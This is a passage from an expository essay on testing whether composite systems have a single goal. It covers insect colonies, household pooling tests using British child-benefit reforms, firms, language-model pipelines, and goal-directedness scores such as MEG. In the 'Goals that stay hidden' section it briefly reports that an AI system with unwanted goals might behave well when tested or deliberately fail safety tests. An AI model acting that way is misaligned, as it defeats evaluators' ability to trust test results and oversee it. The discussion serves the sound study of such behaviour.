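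$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(W_g, Z_g) + \mathrm{E}_g\left[\mathrm{Cov}_g(w, z)\right]$$

The first term measures selection between groups and is positive if groups with more of the trait have more offspring. The second measures selection within groups and is positive if individuals with more of the trait have more offspring than others in the same group. When workers lay eggs, the terms may have opposite signs, because a colony of egg-layers neglects its brood while each egg-layer leaves more sons than her nestmates.

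A group counts as a maximising agent in this sense only if the second term disappears. This happens in a clone, where the members have no genetic differences for selection to act on, and it can happen if policing prevents any member from gaining at the others' expense. In *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, a reply to Okasha, Gardner (2019) states the condition as "absent or negligible" selection within groups. He adds that the result identifies what the group would be maximising but doesn't imply that the group maximises it perfectly.

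Gardner and Okasha disagree about how to describe groups that meet the condition. Okasha holds that a trait with no social aspect belongs to the individuals, even in a clone. Gardner holds that what is best for such a group is also best for each member, so the group-level and individual-level descriptions make the same predictions and are equally valid. He gives the example of a white blood cell engulfing a bacterium. We can describe the cell as pursuing its own genetic interests or as part of a body fighting an infection.

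Most insect colonies aren't clones, so the result doesn't allow us to treat them as maximising one quantity in everything they do. But the result is meant to cover all of a group's traits at once, and a narrower claim can still hold for some of them. If every member does best when the colony finds a safe nest, then what is best for the colony in choosing a nest is also best for each member, as it is in a clone. The colony can then have a single goal in choosing a nest and several conflicting goals in reproduction.

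An investigator judging whether a colony is a single goal-directed agent therefore has to specify which of its activities the judgment covers. In a honeybee colony that is about to swarm, some workers may be eating their sisters' eggs, and a few days later the same workers may be among the scouts that settle on one home for the swarm.

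## Households that cooperate without a single goal

Scouts in a swarm have little reason to disagree about where to live, but a couple may have more reason to disagree about how to spend their money, even if they share a home and a bank account. The standard theory of demand describes individuals, while most spending surveys record what whole households buy, so economists have had to decide whether to treat a household as one decision-maker. They have developed tests that use those purchases to distinguish one decision-maker from several.

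### One utility function or two

Suppose Priya and Tom have £500 a week to spend on clothes for her ($c_P$), clothes for him ($c_T$) and things for their children ($k$). In the unitary model, the couple has one utility function and one budget. If their incomes are $y_P$ and $y_T$ and every price is 1, they solve

$$\max\ U(c_P, c_T, k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_P + c_T + k = y_P + y_T$$

The function might represent a consensus, as Paul Samuelson suggested in 1956, or the wishes of a dominant member, as Gary Becker suggested later.

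In the collective model, which Pierre-André Chiappori developed in 1988 and 1992, each partner has a separate utility function. The model leaves open how they settle their differences. It assumes only that the outcome is efficient, so no other use of the money would make one partner better off without making the other worse off. As *Does personality affect the allocation of resources within households?* (2023) explains, any such outcome solves

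$$\max\ \mu U_P + (1-\mu) U_T$$

subject to the same budget. The bargaining weight $\mu$ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher weight means that Priya's wishes count for more. It may depend on prices and incomes, and also on "distribution factors", which change the partners' bargaining positions without changing what either of them wants. The rules for dividing property after a divorce are one example.

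A couple of this kind would pass the modularity test. If Tom loses interest in clothes, neither Priya's tastes nor the rule that sets the weight changes. The cold-room controller also passed, although its two parts served a single goal, so the test doesn't distinguish the two systems.

This assumes that people's tastes don't change when they move in with someone. *It's complicated* (2026) develops a test of that assumption. The test uses only records of what each household bought to check whether the preferences of people in couples and of single people could come from the same distribution.

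### The pooling test

In the unitary model, the two incomes appear only in the budget, and only as a sum. The couple's demand for any good $i$ at prices $p$ is therefore $q_i(p,\ y_P + y_T)$, which means that

$$\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial y_P} = \frac{\partial q_i}{\partial y_T}$$

Moving £50 a week from Tom to Priya doesn't change the total, so it shouldn't change any purchase. In the pooling test, an investigator moves resources like this between parts, holding the total fixed, and checks whether the whole still makes the same choices.

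To see how a couple could fail, suppose Priya cares about the children's things more than Tom does:

$$U_P = 0.5\ln c_P + 0.5\ln k \qquad U_T = 0.8\ln c_T + 0.2\ln k$$

With £500 to spend, the best purchases for a given weight are

$$c_P = 250\mu \qquad c_T = 400(1-\mu) \qquad k = 100 + 150\mu$$

Suppose also that Priya's weight equals her share of the income.

| Priya's income | Tom's income | Priya's weight | Her clothes | His clothes | Children's things |
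|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £200 | £300 | 0.4 | £100 | £240 | £160 |
| £250 | £250 | 0.5 | £125 | £200 | £175 |

Both sets of purchases cost £500, so the couple could have afforded either in both situations. They strictly prefer the first set in one situation and the second in the other, which no fixed ranking can explain. Yet they waste nothing in either case, and neither partner could gain except at the other's expense, so they cooperate as well as two people can without having a single objective.

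If Priya's weight stayed at 0.4 whatever she earned, the couple would pass. They would always maximise

$$0.2\ln c_P + 0.48\ln c_T + 0.32\ln k$$

which is a single utility function, although it comes from adding up two people's different wishes.

### When British mothers began to receive child benefit

To test whether a couple has a single goal, an investigator needs a change in who receives money that has no other connection to what the couple wants. Comparing couples by how much the woman earns isn't enough, because a woman who takes an office job may need office clothes, and she would buy them even if the couple had a single goal.

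*Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (Lundberg, Pollak and Wales, 1997) examines a British reform that changed which parent usually received government support for children. Before 1977, families received this support partly through a tax allowance, which usually raised the father's take-home pay. By 1979, the government had replaced the allowance with a cash payment to the mother. Fisher (2015), in *British tax credit simplification, the intra-household distribution of income and family consumption*, puts the amount transferred at about 6% of average household spending. Lundberg and colleagues found that after the reform, families bought more women's and children's clothing relative to men's clothing.

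Jennifer Ward-Batts later repeated the analysis with records of individual households. Fisher calculated from Ward-Batts's estimates that spending on women's clothing rose by about 22% and spending on men's clothing fell by about 43%.

The original study had two weaknesses. It used grouped data rather than data on individual households, as Blow, Walker and Zhu mention in *Who benefits from Child Benefit?* (2006). It also had no control group, so a general trend in fashion or in women's employment could have produced the same result. Hotchkiss (2005) revisited the question *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* by looking at childless couples, whom the reform didn't affect, and found that they too had started to spend relatively more on women's clothing. According to Fisher's 2014 working paper, the difference between the two groups' changes wasn't statistically significant. Hotchkiss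 concluded that the evidence could rule out neither bargaining nor pooling.

Her result considerably weakens the original study's evidence, but it doesn't show that couples pool their income, because an insignificant difference may only mean that the data are too noisy. Ward-Batts found no similar shift among childless couples, which makes a general trend a less likely explanation.

The reform also changed the payment's name and form. Blow and colleagues describe a Dutch study whose author argued that parents spend child benefit on children because of its label. A label could explain why British families spent more on children's clothing, but not why spending on women's clothing rose relative to spending on men's.

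Blow and colleagues studied changes in the amount of child benefit between 1980 and 2000, when mothers received it throughout. Couples with one child spent more than half of an extra pound on alcohol, but only when the change was unexpected. This suggests that parents had already protected spending on their children from surprises. A single planner might well treat expected and unexpected money differently too, so a pooling test has to change who receives the money without changing how far ahead they know about it.

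### The same transfer a generation later

In April 2003, Britain again moved money from fathers to mothers. Tax credits for low-paid parents had usually come with the man's wages, but the new Child Tax Credit went to whichever partner the couple named as the children's main carer. By October, 87% of payments to couples went to women. For a two-child family, the average credit was about 8% of weekly spending, so the transfer was at least as large as the 1970s transfer.

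Fisher compared 1,257 couples in which the man's take-home pay was in the bottom quarter with 2,500 in which it was in the middle half, whom the reform affected less. This time the reform had no detectable effect on spending on men's or women's clothing. But the low-income couples cut their spending on gambling by about 34% relative to the others, and spent more on toys and home improvements. Fisher suggests that a man who thinks the relationship might end would rather pay for a holiday now than for a kitchen he may have to leave behind.

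The home improvements result needs caution. Fisher reports a rise of 108.6%, but his coefficient of 2.473 implies a rise of 1,086% ($e^{2.473} - 1$). Before the reform, the comparison group spent an average of £7.89 a week on home improvements, with a standard deviation of £96.79, so a few very expensive jobs may account for much of the rise. As a share of total spending, the rise was about half a percentage point. Fisher also tested 14 kinds of spending, so one or two would probably pass a 10% significance test by chance, although he had predicted the direction of most effects.

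These results still count against pooling. But an investigator who had measured only clothing, because it had responded in the 1970s, would have reported that British couples now pool their income.

### What prices reveal

Another test needs no change in who receives money. It uses compensated price responses, which measure how purchases of one good change when the price of another rises and the household gets just enough extra money to afford its old purchases. If $x$ is the total budget, the response of good $i$ to the price of good $j$ is

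$$S_{ij} = \frac{\partial q_i}{\partial p_j} + q_j\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial x}$$

For a single consumer, this table of responses (the Slutsky matrix) must be symmetric, so $S_{ij} = S_{ji}$. If Priya's weight is fixed at 0.4, a 1% rise in the price of either partner's clothes makes the couple buy 48p more of the other's.

Now suppose that the weight depends on prices. When Priya's clothes become 1% more expensive, living alone would cost her more, so her weight falls by 0.001. In addition to the ordinary response, the couple then spends 25p less on her clothes, 40p more on his and 15p less on the children. Purchases of his clothes therefore rise by 88p instead of 48p. When his clothes become 1% more expensive, purchases of hers still rise by 48p, so the matrix is no longer symmetric.

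If a rise in the price of children's things raised her weight by 0.001, the extra changes would be the same three amounts with the signs reversed. Every price that affects the weight changes purchases in the proportions 25 to −40 to 15, because there is only one weight for it to change. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, proved the general result that an efficient couple's matrix is

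$$S = \Sigma + u v^{\top}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is symmetric, $u$ lists how each purchase responds to the weight, and $v$ lists how the weight responds to each price. The second term has rank one, so all its columns are multiples of $u$. Checking this condition requires at least five goods, because it holds automatically with fewer.

Using Canadian spending surveys, Browning and Chiappori rejected symmetry for couples but not for single people, and the couples' purchases were consistent with the rank-one condition. Lechene and Preston (2000) note that studies of household data often reject symmetry, and a poor choice of equations could be the cause, but then single people would probably fail the test too. Lechene and Preston also state that larger households with $k$ members produce a departure from symmetry of rank $k - 1$, so an investigator could in principle use prices to estimate how many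 decision-makers a household has.

Distribution factors allow a similar check. Moving £50 to Priya changed the three purchases by +£25, −£40 and +£15. If a new divorce law raised her weight by half as much, each purchase should change by half as much. A couple whose purchases responded in different proportions to the transfer and the law wouldn't fit the collective model.

Some households don't cooperate efficiently. *Inefficient bargaining in the family* cites a 1996 study of farming families in Burkina Faso by the economist Christopher Udry. Families put less labour and manure into plots controlled by women than into similar plots controlled by men, so they could have grown more by moving some of both to the women's plots. Such a family would fail the reallocation test as well as the pooling test.

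### Giving cash to mothers or fathers

Randomised trials avoid many of the problems of the British reforms. In *Evidence from a Randomized Evaluation of the Household Welfare Impacts* (2016), Akresh, de Walque and Kazianga studied a two-year programme in rural Burkina Faso that randomly assigned cash transfers to either mothers or fathers. There were similar trials in Kenya, Morocco and North Macedonia. According to GlobalDev, a blog about development research, in most of the trials households spent no more on children when the mother received the money. In the Kenyan trial, the comparison between women and men was too imprecise to exclude a large difference in either direction.

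The exception was a programme in North Macedonia that paid poor families whose children attended secondary school. Researchers randomly chose the municipalities where mothers, rather than household heads, would receive the money. Armand and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of gender-targeted conditional cash transfers on household expenditures*, found that paying mothers raised the share of spending on food by about 4 to 5%. A report for the evaluation organisation 3ie (2019) found a strong difference in food spending at the end of the programme's second year but none at the end of the third. The families may have renegotiated, or the earlier difference may have been partly luck.

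A null result for spending on children is weak evidence of pooling, because both parents may care about their children equally. Suppose Priya and Tom each put a weight of 0.3 on the children's things and 0.7 on their own clothes. They would spend £150 on the children regardless of who received the money. But moving £50 from Tom to Priya would raise spending on her clothes from £140 to £175 and lower spending on his from £210 to £175. The test therefore works best with goods that only one of them wants.

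Couples may also pool only some of their money. *Intra-Household Management of Joint Resources* (2021) rejects complete pooling in Malawian households once the analysis includes income that members earned together. But members partly insured each other's spending on food, which was a large part of their budgets.

### How separate parties can pass

Passing a pooling test for every good wouldn't prove that a couple has a single goal, because two people with fixed bargaining weights behave as though they had one utility function. *Identification of Time-Varying Transformation Models with Fixed Effects* (2020) distinguishes full-commitment models of the household, in which the partners keep to their original weights, from limited-commitment models, in which the weights can change. A couple who settled their weights when they married and kept to them would pass a pooling test afterwards.

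Weights that are stable over a year may still change over a generation. *Gender inequality in expenditure Great Britain 1978 to 2019* (2025) estimates that women's share of household resources relative to men's rose by 12 to 13 percentage points over that period, to rough parity. Some of that rise could come from changes in who lives in the households, so the estimate doesn't mean that each couple renegotiated. Still, an investigator who wants to detect separate parties should look for events that could plausibly alter their bargaining positions, since a small payment might not.

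People can pass without any agreement. Suppose two flatmates have £600 a week between them. Each decides alone how much to contribute to $G$, their total spending on shared furniture and heating, and keeps $c_i$ for private spending. Each has utility $\ln c_i + \ln G$. If both contribute, each does best by setting $c_i = G$.

| Incomes | Contributions | Private spending | Shared spending |
|---|---|---|---|
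| £300 and £300 | £100 and £100 | £200 and £200 | £200 |
| £350 and £250 | £150 and £50 | £200 and £200 | £200 |
| £450 and £150 | £225 and £0 | £225 and £150 | £225 |

Moving £50 from one flatmate to the other doesn't change what they buy, because the one who receives it contributes £50 more to shared things and the other contributes £50 less. They pass the pooling test, but they aren't cooperating well. With equal incomes, both would be better off if each kept £150 and they spent £300 on shared things. Only a transfer large enough to stop one of them from contributing would show that they decide separately.

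### Pooling tests for other systems

The pooling test applies only where the parts can hold a resource separately and have some choice about how to use it. The divisions of a firm hold budgets, so an investigator could move £10,000 from one division's account to another's and see whether the firm's purchases change. The filter and the regulator in the cold room hold nothing they could spend, so the test doesn't apply to them.

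In an artificial system, the resource could be money, computing time or tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. The following method is a proposal, not an established one. Suppose the buyer in the restocking pipeline may use 60,000 tokens per order to compare suppliers, and the shipper may use 40,000 to compare van firms. Either can pass tokens to the other. The engineer moves 20,000 tokens from the buyer to the shipper, tells both models about the change, and compares the plans they produce.

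If the two models serve one goal and can pass tokens without loss, they should move the tokens to wherever further searching would save the most money. The final plans should then be similar in kind and quality to the earlier ones. If each model instead uses the tokens it holds, the pipeline will probably find cheaper vans and more expensive crates. Because language models can give different answers to the same request, the engineer would need many runs with each split. She would also need control runs in which she moves the tokens and then moves them back, in case the announcement itself changes the plans.

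She would learn little from a pass if the models rarely used up their tokens, since moving tokens that neither model needs has no effect. Nor would she learn much from a failure if the models couldn't transfer tokens to each other, because even a system with a single goal would then have to work with the split she imposed. If the surrounding software restored the 60:40 split before every order, the pipeline would pass regardless of the two models' goals, as a couple with a fixed bargaining weight does.

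## Which behavioural tests to add and how to read them together

None of the behavioural tests can simply replace the modularity test, because some systems with a single goal fail them and some systems without a single goal pass them. The table compares the results for six systems. M marks a measured result, D marks one derived from a model or a worked example, a question mark means the result is unknown, and a dash means the test doesn't apply. "Mixed" means the result differs between versions of the system or between studies.

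| Test | Actor and critic | Controller | Pipeline | Firm | Colony | Household |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity | mixed (D) | pass (D) | pass (D) | pass (D) | mixed (D) | pass (D) |
| Changed consequences | pass (D) | mixed (D) | ? | pass (D) | ? | ? |
| Retargeting | pass (D) | pass (D) | mixed (M) | ? | ? | ? |
| Compensation | fail (D) | fail (D) | mixed (M) | ? | pass (M) | ? |
| Reallocation | – | – | ? | mixed (M) | ? | fail (M) |
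| Choice consistency | pass (D) | – | ? | mixed (D) | pass (M) | fail (M) |
| Pooling | – | – | ? | ? | – | mixed (M) |

Only eight of the 42 cells contain measurements. Households have the most, because economists have studied them, and language-model pipelines have the most question marks. The modularity row is based entirely on reasoning about how the parts work, since nobody has replaced a firm's divisions or a colony's ants one by one and recorded the rules the others followed.

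Relying on one test can mislead, as the compensation row shows. The actor-critic learner and the cold-room controller each pursue a single goal, but neither compensates for a faulty part.

### What holds the parts together

Where the parts do work as one, at least one of four things unites them:

- A common goal input: every model in the restocking pipeline reads the same line of text.
- A coordinating signal: the firm's divisions respond to a price for storage, and the actor responds to the critic's scores.
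- Joint design or selection: engineers derive the filter and the regulator from one description of the room, and natural selection favours ants whose colonies do well.
- Feedback through the environment: an ant near the brood responds to the nestmates she meets there, and their number depends on what other ants have done.

The modularity test can miss all four because it holds the goal input constant, treats signals and feedback as ordinary inputs, and usually begins after design or selection has happened.

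An investigator who suspects one of these links can alter it directly by editing a goal input or blocking a signal. For example, if she held the storage price at 6 when garden tools became more profitable, the grocery division would still request 7 units, and the two requests would exceed the space by 2. She has to change the environment and let the designers or the training process respond if she wants to detect joint design. She can test for feedback by removing some of the workers and watching the rest.

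Establishing a single goal takes a series of tests. Finding the link isn't enough, because the same price can coordinate either a firm or a market.

### A protocol

1. Fix the boundary and the grain. Decide what counts as part of the system, including any software that trains or surrounds it, and how finely to divide it.
2. State the candidate goals, and write down what each one predicts for every later step.
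3. Vary the goal in one place (the retargeting test).
4. Change what the system's actions bring about, and give it time to learn (the changed-consequences test).
5. Hinder one part at a time (the compensation test).
6. Move resources. First change one part's prospects (the reallocation test), then shift what the parts hold while keeping the total fixed (the pooling test).
7. Repeat the tests over longer periods and in several domains, offering the same sets of options each time (the choice-consistency test).

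Retargeting is the first experiment because it is usually the easiest to undo. A system that has learned about new consequences may not return to its old state, so the engineer should start each later step with a fresh copy if she can.

| Test | What a pass supports | What a fail supports | Commonest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retargeting | a common goal that someone can set from that place | no common goal, or one that lies elsewhere | deciding what the new goal predicts after seeing the outputs |
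| Changed consequences | rules that depend on what they achieve | fixed rules, perhaps chosen by a designer with a goal | stopping before the system has learned |
| Compensation | parts that respond to a shared outcome | separate jobs, or no spare ability | mistaking overlap between parts for adjustment |
| Reallocation | a total that outranks the parts' own interests | parts that can refuse, or nothing scarce to move | ignoring what each part could keep by refusing |
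| Pooling | one set of priorities, or fixed bargaining weights | separate claims on the resource | measuring only goods that every part wants |
| Choice consistency | a stable ranking | goals that take turns, or strong feedback between parts | using too few options to form a loop |

A behavioural test can distinguish between candidate goals only if they predict different behaviour. If the nearest supplier is also the cheapest, a pipeline that pursues speed and one that pursues low spending will both choose it. The engineer can't tell which goal the pipeline has until she raises that supplier's price enough to make another supplier cheaper.

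Changing the consequences of a system's actions can also distinguish its aims from side effects. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good for the agent. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire. He would still want to start it if Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

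The engineer can apply this to the pipeline by treating each complete plan as one decision. Suppose the pipeline always picks the nearest supplier, which makes deliveries quick and saves fuel. She arranges for a distant supplier to deliver just as quickly. If the pipeline now treats the two suppliers as equally good, speed was its reason. If it still prefers the nearest, she can make the fuel use equal instead. A system may have several reasons, none sufficient alone, so Ward and colleagues look for the smallest set of outcomes that makes the other action just as good.

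### Telling inability from indifference

A system may fail a test because it can't do what the goal requires. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), treats this as a basic problem for behavioural tests. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on grids of different sizes. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, although its instructions were the same.

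They then changed the grids without making them harder, by reflecting, rotating or transposing them, or by swapping the start and the goal. The model did about as well as before. Changes like these are a useful control for the retargeting test. If the pipeline fails to pursue a new goal, the engineer should check whether it can pursue other goals of similar difficulty.

Objects that merely resemble goals can also mislead investigators. In some grids the model needed a key to open a door, and it collected the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in matching grids without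 a key, but with about 100 runs of each kind this difference could easily be chance. An investigator who saw only the detours might have concluded that collecting keys was one of the model's goals.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes new capabilities that arise in a group from new goals. Four models may be able to plan a complicated delivery that none of them could plan alone, but that doesn't mean the group has a goal of its own.

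### Scoring the parts and the whole

Behavioural tests often produce results between a clear pass and a clear fail, so a numerical score would help. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a system by how much better we can predict its choices if we assume that it pursues a given utility function $U$ than if we assume it chooses at random. They call the score maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG):

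$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^* \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi^*(D \mid Pa_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $D$ is a decision with $|D|$ options, and $Pa_D$ is what the system observes before making it. The set $\Pi_U$ contains the model policies. For each average utility that the system could achieve, it includes the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. For a single decision, the model policies have the form

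$$\pi^*(d \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}$$

If $\beta = 0$, the choice is random, and the best option becomes more likely as $\beta$ grows. Including every level of competence means a clumsy system can still count as goal-directed.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model policy also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and its average log probability is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 = -0.50$. Random guessing gives $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69.

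The score can be applied to each of two programs, a buyer and a shipper, and then to the pair. Each morning, a schedule marks the day as frozen or dry, with equal probability. The buyer always orders the kind of goods on the schedule. The shipper doesn't see the order, but on 90% of days it books the kind of van that suits the schedule. The utility is 1 if the van suits the goods and 0 if it doesn't.

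There are four combinations of goods and van, two of them suitable. The best model policy for the pair gives each suitable combination a probability of 0.45 and each unsuitable one 0.05, so the score is

$$0.9\ln 0.45 + 0.1\ln 0.05 + \ln 4 \approx 0.37$$

To score the buyer alone, the engineer asks which order would have been better, given the shipper's behaviour. If she leaves the schedule out of her model, either order would suit the van half of the time. Knowing the utility then doesn't help her predict the order, so the score is zero. If she includes the schedule, ordering frozen goods on a frozen day is clearly better, and the buyer always does so.

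| What she scores | Schedule left out | Schedule included |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 0 | 0.69 |
| Shipper | 0 | 0.37 |
| Both together | 0.37 | 0.37 |

So a whole can have a positive score when all its parts score zero, but a part's score may also depend on which variables the investigator leaves out. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the choice of variables matters a great deal. They interpret the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that the chosen variables provide, so a low score may only reflect a poor choice of variables.

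A high score has a simpler explanation here too, since two programs that blindly followed the schedule would score just as highly. The engineer could test for this by changing the consequences of the programs' actions, for example by having the van firm swap its booking codes so that the code for a refrigerated van now brings an ordinary one. Programs that blindly followed the schedule would keep using the old codes and get a suitable van on only 10% of days, while a pair that pursued suitable vans would learn the new codes.

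As defined, MEG can't distinguish these outcomes, because a reliably bad policy gets the same score as a reliably good one. MacDermott and colleagues mention a remedy, making the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance. The blind pair would then score −0.37 and the learning pair 0.37. They leave using MEG after interventions to future work, so combining it with the changed-consequences test is a proposal.

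Their experiments also suggest testing for goals that a system is unlikely to reach by accident. In a small grid with a cliff along one edge, an optimal policy scored 37.8 when one square counted as the goal and 18.9 when four did. Similarly, full shelves are better evidence of a goal in a busy week than in a week with hardly any customers.

### Agents and devices

MEG compares a goal with pure chance. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare it with a mechanical rule, which is often the more serious rival. They calculate how probable the observed behaviour would be for a collection of goal-seeking agents ($M_g$) and for a collection of devices that only react to their inputs ($M_d$). Starting from even odds,

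$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

The test case was a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. An agent could have any of the balloons as its goal. A device's next move depended on its last move and what was in front of it. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so lower numbers mean a better explanation.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
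|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Changes target, if agents must keep one goal | 64.5 | 92.1 | device |
| Changes target, if agents may switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |

For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the probability of an agent is about 99.9%. The last two rows describe the same path. A firm that pursues its targets in turn, as Cyert and March described, could likewise look like a device to an investigator who assumed its goal never changed.

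The method would also give a different result for the two programs with the schedule. "Follow the schedule" is a simple mechanical rule that predicts their choices at least as well as the goal of suitable vans does, so their behaviour gives little reason to call them an agent.

The answer depends on which devices and goals the observer lists and how much weight the observer gives each. If every possible program counts as a device, some devices are agents written out as programs. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer and describe the result as a subjective probability.

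### Later measures

In 2025, Everitt and colleagues tried to separate effort from ability by estimating a language model's abilities on separate tasks, then working out how well it would do if it used them fully. Arghal and colleagues report that the 2025 study found goal-directedness to be measurably different from performance and consistent across tasks. Suppose the planner gets its part of an order right 80% of the time and the buyer 75%. If their errors are unrelated, they can be expected to get at most 60% of orders right together. A success rate of 58% would mean they were using nearly all their ability, although it looks poor on its own.

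In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) compare the probability of drawing a policy at random with the probability of getting it by drawing a goal at random and then finding a good policy for that goal. In small artificial environments, they trained a classifier to distinguish policies produced in these two ways. They also tried a version on the language model Llama 2, comparing models trained on feedback about a few words with models trained on feedback about every word. The classifier still distinguished these models on a new dataset, but it isn't clear that sparse feedback makes a model more goal-directed.

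Most of these measures were designed for a single policy, and Jørgensen and colleagues say that recent causal definitions of agents don't formally consider groups. Their own one-agent models, such as the coarse graph of the actor and the critic, do cover groups. These models are probably the most relevant of the newer methods for a composite system, but Jørgensen and colleagues have tried them only on idealised examples and simulations.

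### Combining the results

Suppose the engineer has run two of the tests. Nobody knows how often real systems pass them, so these numbers are invented. Suppose 60% of systems with a single goal pass the modularity test, compared with 90% of systems without one. Suppose also that 10% of systems with a single goal fail the retargeting test, compared with 80% of systems without one.

If the tests are independent, meaning that one result doesn't help to predict the other once we know whether the system has a single goal, she can multiply the odds against a single goal by one ratio for each test:

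$$1 \times \frac{0.9}{0.6} \times \frac{0.8}{0.1} = 12$$

| Results so far | Odds against a single goal | Probability of no single goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Passes modularity | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Passes modularity, fails retargeting | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| Passes modularity, passes retargeting | 1 to 3 | 25% |

With these numbers, passing the modularity test is weak evidence, and the retargeting result easily outweighs it.

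The tests may not be independent, because a frozen system passes the modularity test and may also ignore a new goal. Suppose all the single-goal systems that fail retargeting are frozen. They are then 10 out of every 60 single-goal systems that pass the modularity test, or about 17%. If the retargeting failure rate for the other systems stays at 80%, the probability that a system has no single goal is 88% instead of 92%.

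Repeating a test can mislead her more. If the pipeline fails retargeting a second time, multiplying by 8 again would raise the probability to 99%. But if a cost limit in the checker's code caused both failures, she learns almost nothing new from the second. She would learn more from a different test, or from removing the limit and trying again.

The result also depends on the assumed rates. If developers had trained the models together, the goal might well lie outside the text that she edits. If 40% of single-goal systems of this kind fail retargeting, the ratio for that test falls from 8 to 2, and the probability of no single goal is only 75%. She should therefore check whether her conclusion holds across several plausible rates.

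### Order without a goal

Some systems pass behavioural tests because of the rules imposed on their parts. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder showed this in 1993 with computer programs that made random bids and offers in a market. The market captured nearly all of the possible gains from trade when its rules prevented the programs from trading at a loss, and a smaller share when they allowed it.

For example, suppose a seller has a crate that cost her £4 and asks for a random price between £4 and £10. Two buyers value it at £10 and £6, and each bids a random amount up to that value. In each round, a randomly chosen buyer faces a new asking price, until a bid is high enough and the crate sells. The £10 buyer's bid succeeds 30% of the time and the £6 buyer's about 6%. The £10 buyer therefore gets the crate in 84% of cases, and the market achieves 90% of the greatest possible gain on average.

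If the two buyers swap valuations, the crate will usually go to the other buyer. An investigator could mistake this market for a system that moves resources to raise the total, although nobody in it is pursuing a goal. The full reallocation test would make that mistake less likely, because the investigator also checks whether the system can impose losses on its parts, which the rules here prevent.

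A useful control is to replace the parts with random ones that obey the same rules. If random parts achieve 90% of the possible gain and the real ones achieve 95%, only the difference of 5 percentage points can be evidence of a goal.

### Goals that stay hidden

A system can also have a goal that doesn't affect its behaviour under the conditions of the test. Suppose the pipeline coordinates to save money only on very large orders, which make up 1% of the total. The engineer would need to observe about 300 randomly chosen orders to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one large one. Creating large orders on purpose would be quicker, but she would do that only if she had thought of testing order size.

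Sampling more orders won't help if the system behaves differently when someone is testing it. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with unwanted goals might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, to serve those goals. A failed retargeting test would then be weaker evidence than the calculation assumes, because systems with a single goal would fail more often. Records of ordinary operation help if the system can't tell ordinary operation from a test.

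Another option is to examine the system's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues trained separate programs to read a language model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. In a composite system, though, finding a goal inside one part doesn't show that the other parts serve it.

### When behaviour fits more than one goal

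Even with perfect records, several goals may fit the same behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that this makes goal-directedness impossible to measure objectively. A mouse that walks to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and an observer can always add more detail to the description. In their view, a score such as MEG measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

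Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are weaker than they look as evidence that MacDermott and colleagues' definition is too permissive without further conditions. A mouse looking for cheese may behave just like one that wanders at random if the grid contains no cheese or if both directions lead into a black hole. But when nothing the mouse does can affect its utility, MEG gives every policy a score of zero, which seems right. These grids provide no evidence either way, and the remedy is to test the mouse where its choices matter.

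The problem of detail is more serious. Interventions can separate two goals that would lead to different actions in some situation the investigator can create. For example, she could offer the mouse a different cheese, or feed it first. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result that such experiments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. The result assumes an agent that optimises perfectly, sees everything relevant and generalises perfectly to new environments. They consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for language models, so some ambiguity will remain.

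Much of the uncertainty about exactly what a system's goal is doesn't matter for deciding whether it has a single goal. Whether the mouse wants any cheese or only mozzarella, its legs and its nose serve the same end. MacDermott and colleagues prove a related result about means and ends, which implies that if the shipper affects customers' satisfaction only through punctual deliveries, it will score at least as highly for some goal about punctuality as for any goal about satisfaction. The engineer may not be able to tell which of the two goals the shipper pursues, but she can still find out whether the buyer and the planner work towards punctual deliveries too.

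The answer does change if we allow any goal, since every system perfectly achieves the goal of doing whatever it does. The investigator can rule this out by stating the candidate goals beforehand, by leaving the system's own actions out of the utility function, as MacDermott and colleagues recommend, or by giving less weight to goals with long descriptions. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result depends on these choices, but once she has made them, the system can still fail the test.

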